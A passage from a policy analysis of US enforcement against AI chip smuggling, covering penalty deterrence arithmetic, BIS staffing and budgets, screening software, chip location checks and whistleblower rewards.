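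Even if Congress passed the increase soon, it would probably apply only to violations committed afterward, and cases take so long that most of the larger settlements would come after 2030.

At the same meeting, the House committee unanimously approved another bill, which would give the government ten years to bring an export case instead of the usual five. This could help a short-staffed office, because if a tip waits two years for an agent, a five-year limit leaves at most three years to finish the investigation. But managers would have less reason to hurry, and agents could end up with even more open cases.

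### When does an illegal sale pay?

Suppose a customer pays V for a shipment and the seller's profit is a share m of that price. If the government catches the seller, it imposes a fine of 2V. With a chance p of having to pay, the seller's expected gain is:

expected gain = mV − p × 2V

The sale is profitable on average unless p, the chance that the government catches the seller and collects the fine, is greater than m/2, where m is the profit as a share of the price. If the profit is 50 percent of the price, that chance must be more than 25 percent. The size of the shipment makes no difference, because the profit and the fine grow in proportion.

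Forfeiture lowers the threshold. If the government takes the profit as well as the fine, the seller loses 2V + mV when caught, and the threshold falls to m/(2 + m), or 20 percent in this example. If it takes the whole sale price, the seller loses 3V and the threshold is m/3, or about 17 percent. Seizing the goods before the customer pays has the same effect as taking the sale price, because the seller loses the cost of the goods and the expected profit, which total V.

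The table gives the chance of detection needed to make a sale unprofitable.

| What the seller loses when caught | Profit of 20% | Profit of 50% | Profit of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of half the sale price | 40% | 100% | Never enough |
| Sale price only, no fine | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Fine of twice the sale price | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Fine of twice the price, plus the profit | 9% | 20% | 29% |
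| Fine of twice the price, plus the price | 7% | 17% | 27% |
| Fine of four times the price | 5% | 13% | 20% |

The first row is plausible. BIS fined Andritz exactly half the value of the machine parts it had sent to Russia, and GlobalFoundries about 3 percent of the value of its shipments to a listed Chinese company. BIS often has good reasons for a lower penalty, such as a company's cooperation, but it could raise many penalties considerably without a new law. Penalties for small shipments can be a much larger multiple of the shipment's value because the fixed amount applies to each violation. Haas, for example, paid $1.5 million over parts worth about $29,000.

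Forfeiture is also less common than readers might infer from the table. Only ten of the 63 convictions that the Bureau of Industry and Security listed for fiscal 2025 came with a forfeiture order.

Slow cases weaken the fine further. If the seller can earn 10 percent a year on the money in the meantime, a fine of 2V paid after four and a half years costs about 1.3V in today's money. With a 50 percent profit, the threshold rises from 25 to 38 percent. A staff shortage that slows cases can therefore reduce deterrence even when agents eventually solve them.

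These thresholds can be compared with the earlier estimate that criminal charges cover at most a fifth to a quarter of smuggled AI chips by value, and only about 4 percent without the Super Micro case. If the chance of punishment were 23 percent, a fine of about 2.2V, close to the present maximum, would cancel out a 50 percent profit. At 4 percent, the fine would have to be 12.5V, about three times what Self's bill would allow. The 4 percent figure may be the better guide for an ordinary smuggler, but neither figure is a true probability of punishment, because some defendants will be acquitted and some of those convicted will be unable to pay.

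### Adding prison

Prison can deter people whom a fine would not. Suppose a smuggler would pay $6 million to avoid the likely sentence. On a $4 million sale with a $2 million profit, the fine and prison term together cost the equivalent of $14 million, so the threshold falls from 25 to 14 percent. On a $100 million sale with the same profit margin, it falls only to 24 percent, because the fine is already much larger than $6 million.

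That changes if the smuggler has no money to pay the fine. Prison alone would deter the $4 million sale if the chance of conviction were above 33 percent. It would never deter the $100 million sale if one person kept the whole $50 million profit. But several people usually share the profit, and a 17 percent chance of conviction would be enough to deter a broker who earned $1 million on the large sale. Courts also tend to give longer sentences when more money is involved.

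Sentences in recent China cases were much shorter than the 20-year maximum. Of the seven people convicted in fiscal 2025 in cases involving only China or Hong Kong, three got probation and four got prison terms of 4 to 18 months. Sentences in the Russia cases ran up to 70 months. None of the China convictions was for smuggling AI chips, so they may be a poor guide to the sentences defendants in the large chip cases would receive.

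### Offenders who cannot pay or are out of reach

A fine deters only up to the amount the offender can pay. A trading firm set up to handle a single order may hold only a few thousand dollars after passing the money on. Raising the maximum fine from twice the sale price to four times would not deter its owners any further, since the firm would pay neither amount.

Two companies that could pay, Cadence and Hansen Helicopters, accounted for more than 99 percent of the $84 million in criminal fines in fiscal 2025. All the other convicted people and companies were fined about $570,000 combined, though courts often sent the individuals to prison instead. Doubling these smaller fines would have raised the total by less than 1 percent.

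Fines are also hard to collect from people overseas. An American court can order a broker in Shenzhen to pay, but it cannot easily take money from a Chinese bank account. A larger fine makes a difference only if the broker has assets in a country that will cooperate, or expects to travel to one.

BIS uses denial orders instead of fines against Russian airlines that fly American aircraft without permission. Losing American parts and services seriously harms an airline because it cannot replace its fleet quickly, whereas a chip smuggler can replace a banned trading firm in days.

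Larger penalties may still affect smugglers indirectly if they make manufacturers and banks more careful about their customers. They could also bring in more tips. *S. 1473*, which the U.S. Senate has passed, would reward and protect whistleblowers. If the rewards are a share of the penalty, as in some other federal programmes, a larger fine would give an employee more reason to report an illegal sale. Agents would then hear about more violations without searching for them, though they would still need time to check the tips.

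### Penalties in 2024 and 2025

Officials' totals for 2025 differ but are compatible. Peters counted $192 million in penalties and $87 million in forfeitures and restitution for the fiscal year, while Kessler gave a single total of $324 million for the calendar year.

| Period | Civil penalties ($ million) | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
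| Calendar 2024 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | 108 | 171 | 279 |
| Calendar 2025 | 108 | 216 | 324 |

Peters's $192 million is the $108 million in civil penalties plus $84 million in criminal fines. The remaining difference of about $45 million between the two 2025 totals must come from criminal cases that ended in the last three months of 2025, after the fiscal year closed.

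A few cases can greatly change a year's penalty total. Cadence's civil penalty and criminal fine accounted for $174 million of the 2025 total, and the helicopter case accounted for another $75 million. Without these two cases, the calendar 2025 total would have been about $75 million, which is almost five times the 2024 total rather than the twentyfold rise in the official figures. In 2026, the $252 million Applied Materials settlement alone was enough to bring administrative penalties to double the previous year's level.

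These totals are also larger than the amount the government will collect. They include about $48 million for the suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty. They also include a $70 million forfeiture order against one man in the helicopter case, John Walker, who is serving a sentence of almost 34 years and may not have the money.

Kessler told Congress that too many businesses used to treat export controls as "a cost of doing business". A company would behave this way if its expected penalties were smaller than its profits. He presented the higher totals as evidence that this had changed, but they measure BIS's penalties for past violations. To show deterrence, he would need evidence that companies now commit fewer violations, and if penalties deterred everyone, the annual total would eventually fall to zero.

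### Does enforcement pay for itself?

In April 2026 Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new BIS agents would pay for themselves through fines, Roll Call reported. Peters made a similar argument in February, saying the bureau "generates far more in fines, forfeiture, and restitution than it costs".

In fiscal 2025, the $279 million total was about 3.2 times Export Enforcement's $87 million budget. But Peters was talking about the whole bureau, which had a budget of $191 million. The ratio falls to about 1.2 if we use that budget and exclude the suspended part of the Cadence penalty. It would be lower still if we included the cost of the prosecutors, FBI agents and HSI agents who worked on the criminal cases.

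How penalties compare with Export Enforcement's budget also depends on the year. The 2024 total of $16 million was less than a fifth of the budget. Even in fiscal 2025, penalties outside the Cadence and helicopter cases came to about $30 million, or a third of the budget.

Past averages are a weak guide to what new agents would bring in. BIS wants nearly $152 million for 290 more agents and 23 support specialists, so each new agent would have to bring in about $520,000 a year to cover the cost. The existing 150 agents brought in an average of about $1.9 million each in fiscal 2025, but only $200,000 without the two largest cases. Lutnick's claim is plausible if more agents lead to more settlements the size of Cadence's. If BIS already pursues most cases of that size, the new agents would mainly work on smaller ones and would probably cost more than they brought in. Either way, Congress would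 pay their salaries for several years before most of their cases finished.

BIS cannot spend the money from penalties. Civil penalties go to the Treasury, and most criminal fines go to a federal fund for crime victims. Restitution goes to those who suffered the loss, and forfeited money generally goes into law enforcement funds run by the Justice and Treasury departments. Even a record year of settlements therefore does not pay for more agents unless Congress raises the BIS budget.

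This arrangement limits the temptation to choose cases for their revenue but does not remove it. BIS's leaders cite penalty totals when they ask Congress for money, so they have some reason to prefer companies that can pay. A year of work on a solvent manufacturer may produce a settlement worth tens of millions of dollars, while a year on a smuggling ring may produce two prison sentences and no money. Detaining a shipment also brings in no money, even if it keeps thousands of chips out of China.

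The main benefit of export enforcement is supposed to be national security, so the case for more agents doesn't depend on revenue. Congress doesn't expect the armed forces to bring in money either. If lawmakers judge the new agents by the fines they collect, managers will have a strong reason to assign them to corporate cases, and the extra staff might do little to reduce chip smuggling.

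## What would more agents, better data and duties on companies change?

More agents would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigate more of the leads it already has, but most of the cases they opened would not finish until 2032 or later. Analysis software, chip tracking and rewards for whistleblowers could take effect sooner, but they mainly help BIS notice violations. Without more agents, they would send more leads to staff who already have too many. For AI chips, the best combination is probably location checks run by chipmakers and enough agents to investigate the possible violations the checks flag.

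| Remedy | Step it helps | Where cases would wait next | Likely start of large effects | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290 more agents | Investigation | Technical specialists and prosecutors | Around 2032 | $152 million a year |
| Analysis software | Finding suspicious shipments | Agents | Within about five years | $25 million a year |
| Location checks on chips | Noticing that chips have moved | Agents | A year or more after a law passes | $12 million over six years |
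| Rewards for whistleblowers | Tips and evidence | Agents | One to two years after a law passes | Paid from fines |
| Clearer guidance | Preventing violations | – | Months | About $240,000 a year per employee |

### More agents

BIS would probably have little trouble attracting recruits. Gregory Dunlap, who ran its Los Angeles field office until May 2025, told Export Compliance Daily that a job announcement could draw "thousands" of applicants. But he thought new agents might need months or longer to learn the export rules well enough to run an investigation.

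Keeping staff may be harder. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Data Tools, Chip Controls Have Proven Partly Successful* reports that Borman, who also left BIS in 2025, said people could earn more in industry. A Bloomberg report republished as TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* says BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, but that its headcount had fallen by 101 since 2024. The recruits would therefore only have replaced the people the bureau had lost, although most of the new posts are in enforcement and many of those who left handled licences.

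If Congress approves the 2027 request next spring and the new agents start that autumn, they would finish six months of training and open their first cases in spring 2028. Cases usually take four to five years, so those would close in 2032 or 2033. The recruits could help sooner by taking over some cases that are already open.

Training new agents would also take time from experienced ones. The request would add almost two recruits for each of the roughly 150 investigators BIS had in 2025. If those investigators each spent a fifth of their time training recruits, BIS would temporarily lose the work of 30 agents. Hiring over several years would reduce the disruption but delay the benefit.

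The number of technical specialists would have to grow with the number of agents. In 2025 BIS had one specialist for every 4.5 investigators. The 2027 request would add 38 specialists and 290 agents, leaving one specialist for every 6.2 investigators. A House bill would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the usual civil service competition and pay them at senior rates. Each would cost about $390,000 per year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act*. If all 25 worked on enforcement, the ratio would be almost the same as in 2025. But they could also work on licensing, which has lost engineers too.

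The Justice Department would need more prosecutors as well. At the fiscal 2025 rate per agent, 440 agents would produce about 190 convictions a year, up from 65. BIS cannot hire prosecutors, so if the Justice Department does not hire more, BIS will have to settle more cases administratively.

BIS wants to send 40 more officers overseas. If each made 120 end-use checks a year, the 2023 average, they would add 4,800 to the 1,840 that BIS made in 2025. If 6 percent of these extra checks found signs of a violation, as in the Russia checks, agents would get almost 290 more leads a year.

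These officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the consent of host governments, which can limit whom they visit. BIS would need to negotiate new posts country by country. Several people told Bloomberg that its International Policy Office, which worked with allies on export controls, had no staff left by spring 2026.

### Software for finding suspicious shipments

In 2022, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued for better software in *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*. It reported that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the government's trade databases crashed routinely. CSIS forecast that modern software could make analysts five to ten times as productive, but did not measure this at BIS. AI models have since become much better at reading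 company records and invoices, so the possible gain may now be larger.

A screening program would combine export filings, foreign customs data, company registers and lists of restricted parties. It would first match records that refer to the same company despite different spellings and translations, then search for connections such as shared addresses, directors or phone numbers. CSIS gives the example of an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" with the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. In the Malaysian example, the program might flag a trading firm that was three months old, had never bought computers and shared a director with a company in Shenzhen. An analyst would then review the most suspicious results.

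False alarms are a serious problem because nearly all exports are legal. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 32 million yearly dual-use exports is illegal, and the program flags 90 percent of the illegal ones and 1 percent of the legal ones. It would flag about 348,000 exports, and only one in 12 would be illegal. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 32 analysts a full year, and Axelrod had about 40.

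Screening works much better on a narrow group of risky goods. If 2 percent of 20,000 AI server shipments were illegal, the program, with the same error rates, would flag 556 shipments, and about two-thirds of those would be illegal. One analyst could review them in less than three weeks. BIS could therefore get much of the benefit for chips without waiting for a system that covers all exports.

Better screening would still leave agents with more leads than they could investigate. CSIS said analysts were already identifying more companies than staff could inspect, even with poor tools. It therefore recommended 48 more enforcement posts alongside the software. The posts would cost $18.4 million a year, the software $25 million a year for five years, and secure office space another $1.2 million.

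BIS has improved its tools since then, but how much is unclear. Borman described a "significant step up" in the use of data analytics under the Biden administration but did not name the systems. But in December 2024, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS's core systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork fixes. BIS seems to have added newer tools to its old systems rather than replacing them. Dunlap was still calling for an IT upgrade in 2025.

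However good its software, BIS cannot find connections in data it does not have. Borman said the bureau still lacked complete information on goods leaving third countries. Malaysia could fill part of that gap by sharing its customs records for individual shipments, but it might be unwilling to.

### Requirements for companies

Companies can often spot a suspicious sale before BIS can. A server maker knows who placed the order, who paid for it and where its engineers installed the machines. BIS has to find this out later, sometimes with a subpoena.

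BIS's leaders under the Biden administration asked companies to do more of this work. Axelrod and Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, said that "traditional due diligence is not sufficient", particularly for companies with complicated distribution networks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But BIS mostly offered advice and let companies design their own compliance programmes.

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff thought this was too weak. They found that BIS did not require compliance programmes to have any specific component or require meaningful outside reviews. The law firm Miller & Chevalier quotes their conclusion that BIS's "preference for voluntary cooperation" was leading to inadequate controls in the chip industry. The staff had spent 15 months studying AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, and described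 the companies' compliance efforts as "abjectly lacking".

They recommended that BIS make some components mandatory, require regular outside reviews, and charge companies with "knowing" violations if they ignore clear warning signs. They said BIS already has the legal authority to do this, so it could begin without waiting for Congress.

Under such rules, the server maker might have to establish who owned the Malaysian firm and where the servers would run before selling them. BIS would still need people to read the outside reviews and act on those that found problems. But one review of a large supplier could cover thousands of sales, whereas an end-use check usually covers one buyer.

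Mandatory programmes would cost small exporters a larger share of their sales, and a determined insider could still get around them, perhaps with replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case. An outside reviewer who arrived unannounced and switched the machines on would have been harder to fool.

The November 2026 rule on data centres also allows earlier checks on buyers. It requires licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports them. Under the rule, the sale to the Malaysian trading firm would need a licence before the servers left the United States.

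This licence requirement could prevent more diversion than a few extra agents would, and it took effect immediately. An exporter can no longer sell to an unknown Malaysian firm and say later that no licence seemed necessary. But licensing officers have to examine all the new applications, and smugglers may move to countries not on the list.

### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Its House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026 (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 9 December the annual defence bill contained language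 from the act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026), but it had not yet become law.

The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If the defence bill keeps that deadline and the president signs it this month, chipmakers could have until December 2027 to comply. The requirement would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

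The act does not require any one technology, so companies could inspect data centres, sign statements about where the chips are, or use signals from the chips. The choice would greatly affect BIS's workload. Signals would leave most of the checking to chipmakers, while inspections would still need people to visit the sites. Signed statements would take little effort, but a smuggler could lie in them.

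One method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. A computer at a known location, such as Singapore, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

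A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from a chip in the next building. A chip may also fail to reply because its owner has switched it off or disconnected it from the internet for security. If exporters had 125,000 servers abroad and one in 1,000 failed each monthly check for an innocent reason, there would be 1,500 false alarms a year, almost as many as the end-use checks BIS made in 2025.

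This was Dunlap's main objection. He thought companies were not "ready" for the technology and that BIS would waste time investigating false positives. He preferred to trace chips through paperwork, end-use checks and supply chains. In 2024, BIS officials also doubted that location tracking would solve the diversion problem.

Chipmakers could handle many of the alarms themselves by calling the customer, and BIS would need to see only the cases the chipmakers could not explain. Servers tend to move in groups, so a diversion would be much more likely if 500 machines from one order stopped replying in the same week than if one machine did.

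The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. That makes a basic location check look feasible, though a smuggler might be able to defeat it.

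A simpler weakness of on-site inspections is that companies can move the evidence if they know when inspectors are coming. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random.

The act would cost BIS little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. It does not mention agents to follow up alarms among those tasks. The office also expected very few additional people and companies to face penalties, so it was not assuming many new cases.

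The Congressional Budget Office's estimate does not show what tracking would cost chipmakers, because the office treated the security requirements as conditions for getting a licence, which it does not count as a new burden on business. It counted only the cost of giving BIS information on request, which it judged would be below $214 million a year.

Nvidia has started to do more voluntarily. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026), published in the week that Huang testified to Congress, reported that the company announced expanded export control programmes on 30 November. A voluntary programme can start sooner than a legal requirement, but the company can weaken or end it.

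### Rewards for whistleblowers

Insiders and outside researchers sometimes find violations that BIS has missed. An anonymous tip led to three arrests in Singapore over AI servers. The Huawei orders at TSMC were discovered when an independent firm took apart a Huawei chip, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for this kind of information. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026 (Fang 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program*). A House committee had approved a similar bill in April by 43 votes to 1 (FastDemocracy, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Act is not among the three chip bills in the defence package.

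Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a whistleblower would get 10 to 30 percent of the fine BIS collects. If BIS collected the maximum civil fine on the $7.6 million server order described earlier, the whistleblower could earn between $1.5 million and $4.6 million. Non-U.S. citizens could also qualify, including employees of the Malaysian firm.

However, the reward depends on the government collecting the fine, so the Malaysian firm's employee would get nothing if the firm had no money left. Larger rewards would mostly come from tips about server makers and distributors with businesses in the United States. IAPS argues that these companies are involved in enough violations to make the programme worthwhile.

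Compliance staff and auditors, who may be the first to notice a suspicious order, would usually have to report it inside the company and wait 120 days before they could earn a reward by going to BIS. This would encourage companies to fix problems themselves, but a shipment of servers could already be in China by the time BIS hears of it.

The Senate bill would require BIS to decide within 60 days whether each report was credible and to open a formal investigation of every credible one. Managers could not set aside credible but minor tips to concentrate on AI chips. If the requirement added 250 investigations a year and each stayed open for four and a half years, BIS would eventually have about 1,100 more open cases, or seven to eight for each of its 150 agents.

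IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context that save agents time. That is plausible, since an employee with the real delivery records could save an agent months of work. IAPS also says part of the penalty money would go into a fund that could pay for investigating the tips, though it expects the fund to take one or two years to build up. Annual penalties have ranged from $2.4 million to more than $1 billion since 2011, with a median of $29 million, so the fund could be an unreliable way to pay permanent staff.

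A fund that BIS could spend freely would also give it a reason to pursue companies for money. IAPS therefore recommends restricting the fund to rewards and the programme's core work. The Securities and Exchange Commission programme on which it is modelled has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. But the Commission deals mostly with companies it can reach, so its fines are much easier to collect than fines on chip smugglers would be.

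### Slower licences and less guidance

While BIS has been trying to expand enforcement, its licensing side has been losing people. According to the Bloomberg report, nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees have left since March 2024, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director who handled chip licences. Most of the extra money for 2026 went to enforcement posts.

BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licences in 2025. In the first half of that year, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to export to allies such as Canada and Japan, compared with an average of 38 days for all licences in fiscal 2023. The two averages cover different kinds of exports, so the true increase may be smaller than it looks.

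A person familiar with BIS blamed the drop in licences processed on a 15 percent fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these could explain almost the whole drop, because 15 percent fewer applications and 12 percent fewer days would leave about 75 percent of the previous total. But the shutdown began in October, so it cannot explain long waits in the first half of the year, and fewer applications should have shortened those waits.

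Staff losses are one possible cause of the licensing backlog, and BIS's suspension of licensing for months in early 2025 is another. Tighter control by Kessler may also have contributed. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, though the person familiar with BIS denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. If approvals do wait for Kessler, hiring more licensing officers would help only with the steps before his review.

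Slow licensing also affects enforcement, because the new licence requirements for Malaysia and its neighbours depend on officers having time to question unusual buyers. Officers rushing to clear a backlog may approve exports to a front company that an investigator later has to pursue for years.

BIS has also given companies less help. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, by the trade lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026), reported that many of the bureau's activities had "paused or slowed" after years of extensive outreach and published guidance. *Mind the Gap*, a CSIS analysis from November (Powers, 2026), similarly found that Commerce was emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and proposed steps to keep the burden on companies manageable.

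The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the official code of regulations more than a year after BIS dropped it, according to Miller & Chevalier. An exporter that read only the code would have followed requirements that BIS had abandoned.

Supporters of outreach argue that preventing violations through clear guidance costs less than investigating them. BIS's own leaders once called effective compliance "the first component of effective enforcement". A rough calculation supports this for accidental violations. The average case takes 69 hours of agent time a year for four and a half years, or about 310 hours in total, a sixth of an agent's working year. If an agent costs about $520,000 a year, as the 2027 request implies, each case costs roughly $90,000. An employee who wrote guidance and answered exporters' questions for $240,000 a year would cover that cost by preventing three cases a year.

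The calculation assumes that BIS would have found and investigated all three violations. If BIS would have missed two of them, the guidance would save agents less time, though it would still stop the harmful exports. There is no good measure of how many violations guidance prevents, and BIS would need one to decide how to divide its money between advisers and agents.

Guidance might have prevented a mistake like Exyte's, but it would not stop someone who fills a warehouse with replica servers. It would help chip enforcement mainly by reducing honest mistakes, which would leave agents more time to pursue smugglers.
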